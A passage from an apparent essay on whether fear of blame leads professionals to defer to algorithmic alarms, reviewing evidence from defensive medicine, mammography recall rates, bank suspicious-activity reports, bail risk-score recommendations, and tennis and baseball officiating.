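In almost all of these experiments, people imagine a single case and answer alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury sees them. But settlements depend on what lawyers think a jury would do, so the answers are still relevant to doctors. They are much weaker evidence about how an employer, a licensing body or a newspaper would react.

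Each story also begins after something has gone wrong. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk depends on both how likely harm is and how people will judge her if it happens. If a radiologist is nearly sure that an alarm is false, dismissing it will rarely lead to a lawsuit, no matter how harshly a jury would judge her if it did.

More importantly, the 2025 and 2026 radiology experiments include no false alarms, so no radiologist in them confirms a wrong alert and sends a healthy patient for a biopsy. They show that people blame a radiologist more for a miss if it follows a correct alarm, but they don't compare blame for misses with blame for false alarms, which a test of asymmetric blame requires.

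The appendicitis trial comes closer, because in some versions the doctor operated on a patient with few symptoms. Jurors were harder on doctors whose decisions didn't fit the symptoms, whether the doctors operated when the signs were weak or held back when they were strong. According to the 2006 summary, jurors who found the doctor liable punished him more for going against the score, whether it favored surgery or not. Such a penalty would make a reviewer defer to the machine both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't, and it gives her no special reason to fear a miss.

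The chemotherapy studies allow a rough comparison of the two errors when both do the same harm. A doctor who injures a patient by following a machine's advice to give five times the usual dose resembles a reviewer who confirms a false alarm. A reviewer who dismisses a real alarm is more like a doctor who rejects that advice and keeps to the usual dose, with equally bad results. In 2020, Americans rated the doctor who kept to the usual dose about half a point lower, but the three later samples showed no clear difference. People may react differently to a missed tumour and a needless biopsy, but on these ratings they blame the two kinds of error about equally when they know the harm was the same. Much of the imbalance a reviewer faces would then come from false alarms whose harm nobody discovers, and changing jurors' attitudes would do little about those.

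## Whether fear of blame changes professional decisions

The fact that people are judged harshly for ignoring alarms can help explain deference to AI only if professionals change their decisions to avoid that judgment. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from medicine, and almost none of it involves an AI system.

Doctors say that fear of lawsuits affects their decisions. In 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania physicians in six specialties that attract many claims, including radiology, emergency medicine and obstetrics. About 93% said they practised defensive medicine, according to *Defensive Medicine in Israel*. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* lists their defensive practices, including ordering too many tests, making unnecessary referrals and avoiding high-risk patients.

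That figure is a poor guide to how much care is defensive. According to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*, the researchers chose Pennsylvania because several insurers had just left the state and the others had raised their premiums sharply. The doctors also stood to benefit from limits on lawsuits. And a doctor who orders one needless scan a year can truthfully say she practises defensive medicine.

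Doctors also have several motives for ordering the same test. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, a 2026 survey of 211 doctors, 37% said they ordered extra investigations when patients pressed them to, while only 7.6% had been sued. Lawsuits against colleagues may affect doctors' decisions more than lawsuits against themselves. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a small survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, 83% of those whose colleague had been sued had reconsidered a decision because of possible litigation, compared with 54% of the rest.

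### Patients who cannot sue

A better test is whether doctors change how they treat patients when their legal risk changes. In the 1980s some American states limited malpractice liability and others did not. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared how treatment changed in the two groups of states, using elderly patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, who were in hospital with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. Direct limits on liability, such as caps on damages, reduced hospital spending by 5–9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

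Kessler (1999), *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, a later account of this work, reports a larger fall for patients with milder heart disease than for those with heart attacks. This would be expected if the extra care was defensive, because doctors have more discretion when a patient is less ill. The extra care may have done a little good, but it cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

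States that limit lawsuits may differ from other states in ways that researchers cannot fully adjust for. The American military offers a cleaner comparison, because service members cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base, but can sue if they go to a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared the inpatient care that service members received on and off base. Military hospitals might treat everyone less intensively, so the study subtracted the difference between on-base and off-base care for families, who could sue in both places. It also examined what happened when the military closed base hospitals, which sent service members to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

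Inpatient spending was about 5% lower by both methods when patients could not sue. Frakes and Gruber call this "suggestive evidence" and found no measurable harm to patients. The difference in diagnostic testing was much larger, at 22%, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Kessler also reports that legal pressure affects diagnosis more than treatment.

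Diagnostic testing is the part of medicine most like confirming an alarm, since the doctor acts on a possibility and the main harm from being wrong is a needless procedure. If the military result held elsewhere, doctors would not order about 22 of every 100 tests they now order for patients who can sue if those patients couldn't sue. That is a real effect, but far smaller than the strong version of the blame account requires. By comparison, in the earlier example of 100 alarms, a penalty of 15 for a wrongly dismissed alarm raised the number of cases the reviewer acted on from 20 to 50, so 60% of her actions were defensive. With a penalty of 95, 80% were defensive.

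The comparison is rough, and 22% could be too low an estimate of the effect of blame in general. A military doctor whose patient dies after a missed diagnosis can't be sued, but she still has to face her superiors, her colleagues and the family. Service members are also younger and healthier than most hospital patients, so doctors may have found it easier to leave out a test.

Deciding whether to admit a patient whose chest pain is probably harmless closely resembles deciding how to handle a doubtful alarm. The civilian study *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more of these patients in states and years with more malpractice claims. This is only a correlation, and places with many lawsuits may have other reasons for cautious medicine.

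### Why some reforms changed nothing

Other reductions in legal risk have had little effect. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, made it very hard to sue over emergency care by requiring patients to prove gross negligence, which in Texas roughly means that the doctor knew serious injury was likely and went ahead anyway. Diagnostic Imaging's *Even malpractice reform docs are still defensive* describes a study that compared emergency visits by Medicare patients in these states with visits in neighbouring states from 1997 to 2011. CT and MRI use did not fall in any of the three states that changed their laws, and charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by about 4%.

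Texas also capped damages in 2003. In a 2012 study, Myungho Paik and colleagues compared Texas counties where claims had been common with counties where they had been rare. If fear of lawsuits had been raising spending, the cap should have lowered it most in the first group, but it did not. Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman later extended the work to all nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Cato Institute's *Do doctors practice defensive medicine revisited* reports that Medicare's hospital spending did not change significantly, while its spending on physicians' services rose 4–5%.

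Insurance explains part of this. An American doctor rarely pays damages herself. Her insurer does, and Kessler notes that her premium depends only weakly on her own record. A cap on damages therefore mostly saves the insurer money. The doctor still bears the time spent on her defence, the distress and the harm to her reputation. In the 1990s a claim took about four years to resolve, and a cap doesn't spare her any of this unless it discourages the patient from suing at all.

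In the threshold model's terms, insurance does not cover most of a doctor's penalty for a miss. Kessler and McClellan estimated from their later data that cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment for heart patients by about 6%, and that settling claims six months sooner would cut hospital costs by 2.8%. Nobody had tried these reforms, but the predictions fit other evidence. *The Impact of State Tort Reforms on Imaging Utilization* found that reforms that made it harder to sue seemed to reduce doctors' orders for X-rays more than reforms that cut payouts, although most of the effects were only 1–2%.

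That explanation doesn't cover the emergency doctors, who kept ordering scans after a new law made it much harder for patients to sue them successfully. They may not have known the details of the law or trusted it. They may also have cared more about the patient, or about what colleagues would think of a missed stroke, than about being sued. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a review of research on caesarean sections, found that doctors who had never been sued could still be afraid because they had heard about a colleague's case or thought about what a lawsuit would do to their time and reputation.

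Many American doctors also earn more when they provide more care, so they have a financial reason to order the same tests that protect them from lawsuits. In a law review article, Frakes argues that this can hide the effect of liability, because removing the legal motive leaves the financial one in place. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, which may be why immunity has a visible effect on them. Paik and colleagues suspect that Kessler and McClellan's older results no longer apply, because Medicare was still introducing fixed prices for hospital stays when the patients in that study were treated.

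In childbirth, more liability sometimes leads doctors to intervene less. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to compare two kinds of reform. Caps on damages for pain and suffering increased caesarean sections and complications of labour, while changes to the "deep pockets" rule reduced both. Under that rule, a patient harmed by several parties can collect the whole sum from whichever can pay, often the hospital. Without it, each party pays its own share, so a careless doctor can no longer count on the hospital to cover her share.

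Doctors performed more caesareans after the reform that gave them less to lose, and fewer after the one that gave them more to lose. An unnecessary caesarean, unlike a needless scan, is a visible operation that may injure a healthy woman, so people can blame a doctor for operating as well as for waiting. These results suggest that blame can restrain doctors when the harm from acting is visible.

Even so, the evidence on caesareans is mixed. The review cites one American study in which 17% of clinicians who had been sued recommended a caesarean, compared with 11% of those who had not. Being sued may have changed how they practised, or clinicians with riskier patients may both operate more and be sued more.

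Most estimates of the total cost of defensive medicine are also modest, at less than 3% of American health spending, according to the review *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions*. The review also cites research in which doctors with the highest hospital spending per patient faced a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for those with the lowest. The two groups may have had different patients, but if spending caused even part of the difference, extra tests do protect the doctors who order them.

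### American and British mammograms

Screening mammography is the closest medical parallel to alarm review, because most recalls are false alarms and lawsuits are mostly about missed cancers. *Malpractice in Radiology* cites American research that found about 15 diagnostic error claims per 1,000 radiologists each year, most commonly about breast images.

In 2003 Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues compared 5.5 million mammograms from the United States and Britain. UCSF's *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003) reports that American radiologists recalled women twice as often and American doctors performed two to three times as many open surgical biopsies, but doctors in the two countries found cancer at similar rates. The researchers projected that over ten years of screening, 40–50% of American women would have at least one false alarm, compared with 15% of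 women in England.

The gap was just as clear among women of the same age at the same stage of screening. Tanner, writing for CBS News, reported that one large American programme recalled 14.4% of women aged 50 to 54 after their first mammogram, while the British programme recalled 7.6%. The American programme therefore recalled 68 more women per 1,000 screened.

More recent figures also differ, though they aren't strictly comparable. Becker's Hospital Review's *Breast cancer screening recall rates, by state* puts the American rate at 9% for the year to June 2024, based on Medicare claims. In Northern Ireland, radiologists recalled 5.1% of women at their first screen in 2023–24, according to HSCNI's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026). First screens usually lead to more recalls because radiologists have no earlier images for comparison, so these figures probably understate the gap.

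Smith-Bindman's team suggested that fear of lawsuits might lead American radiologists to recall women with only a slight chance of cancer. If that fear explained the whole gap in recall rates between the two systems, half of American recalls would be defensive, but the systems also differ in several other ways.

Practice may also explain why British radiologists recalled fewer women than American ones. They had to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while Americans had to read only 480. Someone who reads ten times as many should be better at telling a tumour from a harmless shadow, and could recall fewer women without missing more cancers.

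Radiologists also work under recall targets. According to Northern Ireland's annual report, screening units must keep their recall rate below 9% at first screens, and preferably below 7%. The American College of Radiology recommends no more than 12%, but AuntMinnie's *DBT has lower recall rate in large U.S. study* cites surveys in which fewer than two-thirds of radiologists met that limit. In more recent data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures* (2026), 71.5% of 165 radiologists who read 3D mammograms were within the recommended range.

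Targets are only partly an alternative to the blame explanation. A target makes false alarms count against the radiologist even if no woman complains, so it works like the penalty for confirming a false alarm that raised the reviewer's threshold in the earlier model. British radiologists may recall fewer women because their recalls are counted, with consequences that are not the same in America. If so, the difference comes from how the two countries judge their radiologists, though not necessarily from lawsuits.

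Large gaps in recall rates can arise without lawsuits. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* cites a comparison in which recall rates at first screens ranged from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States. The British rate of 7.6% was about five times the Dutch rate, while the American rate was only about twice the British one, and neither European country is known for malpractice suits on the American scale.

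Patients' expectations also differ. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists overestimate mammography malpractice risk*, Berlin says that promoters of screening oversold it. A woman who believes that a mammogram saved her friend's life will believe that she is dying because a radiologist missed her tumour. That belief leads to lawsuits, but it may also lead women to demand further tests and radiologists to offer them out of sympathy.

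The lower British recall rate may not be the right one. The University of Wisconsin's *Fewer mammography recalls associated with higher rates of breast cancers* describes an analysis of British data in which lower recall rates went with more cancers found between screenings. The researchers want a minimum recall rate as well as a maximum. Some of the extra American recalls may therefore be worth making, whatever the motive.

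### Radiologists who worry more do not recall more

AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls* reports on a survey of radiologists in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire. Joann Elmore and colleagues compared the answers of 124 of them with how often they recalled women in practice. About 72% said that concern about malpractice had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended further imaging, and 58.5% said the same of biopsies. Their recall rates ranged from 1.8% to 26.2%, but Elmore's team found no direct association between those rates and how worried a radiologist was about malpractice.

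Past claims were not linked to higher recall either. Radiologists who had faced a claim unrelated to mammography recalled 8.9% of women, while those who had never faced any claim recalled 11.2%. A press release on the study, RSNA's *Medical Malpractice Concerns Lead to More Breast Biopsies* (2005), reported what the radiologists said about themselves but omitted that the study found no link to recall, so its title overstates the findings.

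Elmore's team suggested that radiologists may overestimate how much lawsuits affect them, or that they may all practise defensively whether or not they have been sued, so comparing them would reveal no difference. Radiologists' beliefs about risk give the second explanation some support. DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging* reports that radiologists surveyed in 2002 put their chance of being sued in the next five years at 41%, although only 8% had reported a claim in the previous five. If nearly all radiologists greatly exaggerate the risk, their levels of worry may differ too little to distinguish the cautious from the bold.

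A comparison like the military one could settle the matter. Researchers would need to study radiologists who read mammograms both for women who can sue and for women who can't, and check whether each radiologist recalls the two groups at different rates. Without such a study, the mammography evidence is consistent with either a large effect of blame or almost none.

### Banks that cry wolf

Banks have to tell the authorities about transactions that might involve money laundering. They face heavy fines for failing to report one that does, but rarely any penalty for reporting too many. American law protects a bank from lawsuits over the reports it files and forbids it to tell the customer, so a person wrongly reported has almost no chance to find out and complain.

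Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, analysed the effect of raising fines on banks that fail to report suspicious transactions. A bank knows more about its customers than investigators do, so its reports help them by identifying the transactions it finds suspicious. Higher fines lead the bank to also report transactions it finds less suspicious. Beyond a certain point, additional reports leave investigators with less information because the serious cases become harder to find.

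Suppose a bank examines 1,000 unusual transfers. Ten have a 50% chance of being money laundering, 90 have a 10% chance and 900 have a 1% chance. The bank pays 1 to file a report, and it pays a fine if it fails to report a transfer that proves to be laundering. It therefore files a report whenever the chance of laundering times the fine exceeds 1. Investigators have time for 50 reports and cannot tell which transfers the bank found most suspicious.

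| Fine | Bank reports transfers above | Reports | Share that are real | Real cases investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 20 | 5% | 100 | 14% | 7 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 2.3% | about 1 |

Raising the fine from 5 to 20 helps because the investigators have time to spare and the bank now reports more real cases. At 200 the bank reports every transfer, which protects it completely from fines, but investigators do no better than if they had picked 50 transfers at random.

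The loss depends on investigators not knowing how suspicious each report is. If the bank marked its reports honestly, investigators could examine the ten most serious and 40 of the middle group and find about nine cases, even with a fine of 200. But a bank that fears blame for underrating a report has a reason to mark them all as urgent.

Needless scans mostly burden the patients who have them and whoever pays for them. Needless reports also make good reports less useful. The same could happen to AI alarms wherever confirmed alarms go to other people with limited time, such as a conference of radiologists.

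Evidence from banking supports the model only in part. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that in most of the countries they examined, banks' reports of suspicious transactions increased and their quality fell, even though governments had changed the rules to discourage excessive reporting. They attribute this to fear of sanctions, but the Netherlands was an exception. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared inspected Italian banks, before and after the inspection, with uninspected ones. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. That fits the step from 5 to 20 in the table, where pressure produces more real cases and more false ones. Italian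 banks may not have reached the point where further pressure does harm.

American banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury bureau that collects them. Few seem to get an individual response. In a 2018 survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks and wants lighter reporting duties, those that kept records said law enforcement had followed up a median of 4% of their reports. That figure leaves out reports that investigators search later without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2020 that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports from banks and other firms in their investigations. A report that nobody reads on arrival may still be useful years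 later, when its subject comes up in another case.

The same survey provides more direct evidence on deference. Much of a bank's monitoring starts with software that flags unusual transactions, which staff then decide whether to report. The 19 institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Staff dismissed the great majority of alerts even though they worked under rules that punish misses and almost never punish false alarms. They could check alerts against customers' records, and a report takes far longer to write than a note closing the case. Fear of fines may well have made them over-cautious, leading them to report transactions they thought harmless, but it did not make them defer to the software. The malpractice studies also show only over-caution, since no machine had recommended that those doctors order more tests.

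## Whether blame pushes people towards what the algorithm says

Heavier blame may make people more cautious without making them defer to an algorithm. To show that it makes them defer, a researcher would have to change only the consequences they face for an error and see whether their decisions move towards the algorithm's answer. No study does exactly this, but a few studies of bail judges and sports officials come close.

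### Release recommendations in Kentucky

A court officer in Kentucky interviews each person booked into jail, calculates a risk score and phones a judge within 24 hours. In 2011 the score ran from 0 to 24 and was based on twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had another case pending (seven points) or a prior felony conviction (one point). The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), and then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

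In June 2011 a new state law, meant to reduce the number of people in jail, began recommending no money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright used this change and data on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. If recommendations influence judges only by telling them how risky a defendant is, the law should not have changed their decisions, because they could already hear the risk level.

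The first of Albright's two research designs compares the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones. Anything that made judges generally more lenient should have affected both groups. Before the law, judges released 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group without money bail. Afterwards that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13.

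The second design uses only defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is hardly less risky than someone with 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law, being just below the cut-off raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation can't account for all of that, because the judge also hears "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the cut-off more often have a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, when being just below the cut-off raised the chance by 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier effect leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, that is an increase of about 40%.

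The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had perhaps ignored, so part of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing the level for the first time. Albright estimated how common this was from the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The effect of the "low" label was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

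As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label added no new information. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright attributes this to the law reducing the blame judges could face for mistakenly lenient decisions. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Judges in New York have openly blamed the law, telling courtrooms that they released people only because it forced them to.

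If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can answer that the official advice was to release him. This cover reduces the blame she can expect for a miss, so she demands money bail only when the risk is higher. The Kentucky judges were therefore following advice to be more lenient, which is the opposite of an alarm. The law never advised anyone to be harsher, so the study can't show whether judges would have been afraid to reject such advice.

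Albright gives some anecdotes that suggest blame does push people towards what the algorithm says. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about software that predicts self-harm, found it hard to imagine letting someone go after such a warning. These stories show that people expect a penalty for dismissing an alarm, but not that the penalty changes what they do.

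After June 2011, Kentucky recommended release for all defendants except high-risk ones. The rate of lenient bail for high-risk defendants hardly changed, which is a small piece of evidence that judges did not take the missing recommendation as a warning.

### Other reasons to follow a recommendation

Albright measured bail decisions and inferred the reduction in blame. The paper's model allows only two explanations: recommendations carry information about risk, or they change the consequences of errors. The results rule out the first as a full explanation, but other explanations fit them as well as reduced blame does. Judges may think they ought to do what elected lawmakers ask, which would not apply to advice from a software company. The law also showed them that the legislature thought they were jailing too many people, and some may have agreed. Judges also now had to give a reason for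 overriding a recommendation, and although saying "flight risk" takes very little work, a judge with no strong view might not bother.

A revised version from March 2026 is more cautious. Albright kept the 30–40% estimate in the abstract but changed the explanation. The old abstract said that recommendations may reduce judges' liability, while the new one says only that they may change "the cost of certain decisions", which also covers the nuisance of giving a reason.

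Other studies have found similar effects, but their cause is also uncertain. Albright cites research by David Hausman on American immigration detention, where release rates halved after the authorities removed the software's release recommendations. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes. Albright also cites a study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues, which used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that wrongly high or low recommendations affected the sentences judges gave. This does not show whether the judges feared criticism, because judges who trusted the guidelines would have followed the mistakes just as readily.

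Whatever caused the 15-point rise from the original 31%, judges still demanded money from more than half of the people for whom the law advised against it. New York judges also often went against similar advice. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that from 2021 to 2023 they followed recommendations to release people without conditions in 51% of nonviolent felony cases and only 30% of violent ones. An official recommendation may give judges little protection from blame when a release that goes wrong would be front-page news. But judges may also simply think that a violent charge deserves more weight than the tool gives it.

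The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a researcher's account of interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials in one American state, where judges routinely ignored a tool that predicted reoffending. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some didn't know that their courts were supposed to be using it. Lack of trust explains these interviews much better than blame does, because a judge who expected to be blamed for dismissing a warning would at least have wanted to know what the warning was.

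### Judges facing an election

If judges follow algorithms to protect themselves, they should do so most when they are about to face voters. Angelova and colleagues tested this by comparing bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections with judges who did not. Their data cover 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the 55 judges were up for re-election in 2017. The two groups saw very similar defendants. In both groups, defendants averaged about 9.8 prior arrests, 43% of cases involved a felony charge, and the algorithm recommended detaining 20% of defendants.

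Judges up for re-election became "much more likely" to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Over the whole period, according to the online appendix by Angelova and colleagues, judges released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, so they could have followed it much more often.

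This is the most direct evidence that blame makes people act on alarms. The algorithm's accuracy did not rise for a few months and then fall, and overriding it did not become more work. Judges' attention could vary with the electoral calendar, since a judge who expects scrutiny may read each file more carefully. But careful reading would have led her to follow the good recommendations and reject the bad ones, which should have reduced misconduct before trial, and misconduct changed little.

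The election may still have made judges harsher on everyone, which would be over-caution rather than deference. Suppose that, at the study's rates, the algorithm flags 20 of 100 defendants, and a judge detains 7 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80. An approaching election then makes her detain four more people, and she picks those who seem most dangerous to her without looking at the algorithm. Flagged defendants tend to be riskier, so three of the four might be flagged. Her rate of following detention recommendations would then rise from 35% to 50%, while her detention rate for the others would rise only from 12.5% to about 14%. She would seem much more deferential, although the algorithm had no influence on her.

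Comparing defendants who score just above and just below the algorithm's cut-off would be a better test, because they are almost equally risky. Only a judge who defers to the algorithm would become harsher before an election on defendants above the cut-off but not on those below it. Until someone reports that comparison, the election study is strong evidence that blame affects bail decisions, but weaker evidence that blame makes judges rely on the algorithm.

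The lack of a detected change in misconduct also doesn't rule out a small fall. Following the algorithm more would not necessarily help much, even though Angelova and colleagues found in their main bail study that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it. The study's figures imply that only about 18% of flagged defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. If judges released ten percentage points fewer of the flagged fifth, total misconduct would fall by about a third of a percentage point, which would be hard to detect, and about nine of every eleven extra people in jail would neither have missed court nor been arrested again.

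### Officials whom a machine can overrule

Professional tennis shows what happens when the machine gives no advice. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Officials make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. If a challenged call doesn't match that result, a stadium screen shows everyone the mistake and the call is reversed.

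During a rally, a wrong "out" call is harder to correct than a wrong "in" call. If an official calls a ball "in" and it was out, the reversal settles who won the point. If she calls it "out" and it was in, her call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or have it replayed. Players can dispute that decision too.

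*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye recorded where the balls landed in both periods. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Taken alone, that fall could be due to chance, but the fall for balls 20 to 40 mm inside was larger and clearer. The difference between the changes on the two sides of the line was 14.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

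Officials had moved their threshold and now gave the benefit of the doubt to "in". Better eyesight or concentration should have made both kinds of mistake rarer, and relying on the machine to catch their errors should have made both more common. An "out" call stops play, so it resembles acting on an alarm, and a mistaken one is like a false alarm. Here the false alarm was the more embarrassing error, and officials became less willing to act. Blame pushes people away from whichever mistake will have worse consequences for them, which does not always make them more cautious.

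Under review, players got 34% of mistaken "in" calls reversed but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. An official who had weighed the two mistakes equally before review, and then wanted only to avoid reversals, should have called more balls out. A reversed "out" call would have to be at least 1.6 times as unpleasant for her as a reversed "in" call to explain the shift towards calling balls in.

Learning is a plausible rival explanation. The table shows mistakes per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line.

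| | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" |
|---|---|---|
| Original calls before review | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Original calls under review | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Mistakes that challenges corrected | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Mistakes left standing | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Before Hawk-Eye reviews were introduced, officials wrongly called balls out more often than they wrongly called them in, which fits research on how people see fast-moving objects. Under review, the two mistakes were almost equally common. Officials may have learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling too many balls out and corrected for it without any thought of embarrassment.

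Within a match, officials moved away from whichever mistake a challenge had just exposed, as both explanations would predict. But each reversal of an "out" call moved later close calls about nine points more than each reversal of an "in" call did. Fear of the messier dispute explains that difference more naturally than learning does. Almog and colleagues say they cannot separate these mechanisms, although a leading official told them that nobody had instructed officials to call more balls in. The evidence is also limited because only seven tournaments in the data took place before review was introduced. When they compared only events that appeared in both periods, the difference between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and could have been due to chance.

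The same study counts against the idea that people stop trying once a machine can correct them. Officials' overall error rate near the line was about one percentage point lower under review, which could be chance. But it rose by 7.3 percentage points for serves landing within 20 mm of the line, which are the fastest balls and among the hardest to judge.

Major League Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026. Umpires still decide whether each pitch is a strike, meaning that it passed through a zone over home plate, but players can challenge the call and have cameras settle it. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026 in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*. They measured separately where umpires drew the edge of the zone and how sharply umpires distinguished pitches on either side of it. In 2026 the edge moved inwards, towards the automated zone,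 by more than earlier trends would predict. Sharpness stayed on its earlier trend, so umpires, as in tennis, changed their threshold more than their ability to tell strikes from balls.

For four-seam fastballs near the edge of the strike zone, umpires called strikes on 25% of pitches outside the zone, down from an average of 42% in earlier seasons. They still called balls on 15% of pitches inside the zone. For changeups, a slower pitch, they called balls on 18% of pitches inside the zone, up from 13%.

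The league introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time, so umpires may partly have been applying the new rule. The definition did not change during a game, though, so it does not explain how umpires responded to reversals. After a challenge showed that an umpire's zone was too small at one edge, the zone grew at that edge for the rest of the game. Challenges showing that the zone was too large seemed to shrink it, but that result was less certain. Lee and colleagues could not detect either change at the start of the umpire's next game. If umpires had learned something lasting, the changes should have persisted, so a brief wish not to repeat a public mistake seems a somewhat better explanation. Almog and colleagues also cite a study by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues, in which umpires' thresholds shifted within games when the pressure from challenges was lopsided.

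These officials had not seen a machine's opinion, so they could not have deferred to one. But the sports evidence shows that people adjust their threshold when the consequences of error change, even in a split-second judgement. Whether this brings them closer to an algorithm's advice depends on what the people judging them think of that advice. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which concern about their image led people to disregard an AI system's recommendations, and in which workers used AI less when an evaluator could see them relying on it.

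### Software that marks mammograms

Effort and trust cannot easily explain why judges' decisions followed the electoral calendar, or why line officials changed their calls because of a machine whose answer they had not seen. Radiologists' behaviour is harder to explain by blame in breast screening, where they see actual alarms and a missed cancer can bring a lawsuit.

Early evidence seemed to fit the idea that blame pushes radiologists towards what the algorithm says. Computer-aided detection, a precursor of today's AI systems, marked suspicious spots for radiologists to look at again. A 2007 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues covered 43 American facilities, seven of which had installed the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about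 a fifth, with no clear increase in the cancers found. Radiologists may have been afraid to dismiss a mark, but they may also have trusted the software too much or found something doubtful when they looked again.

The effect did not appear in later practice. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 American digital mammograms read with such software and 130,000 read without it, all taken from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with the software and 91.4% without it. If fear of lawsuits had caused the earlier rise in false alarms, the rise should have persisted, because patients could still sue over a dismissed mark. It is more likely that radiologists had learned that nearly all the marks were false. The two studies covered different facilities and equipment, so their results are only roughly comparable.

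Lehman's team also found that radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it. They may have expected to be excused for missing a cancer that the software also missed, or they may have stopped looking carefully at areas it didn't mark.

Both studies describe software that is now obsolete. The best evidence on current systems comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. The AI system chose which examinations needed two readers and marked suspicious spots. In the final results, published in 2026, screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so AI support did not raise the false alarm rate.

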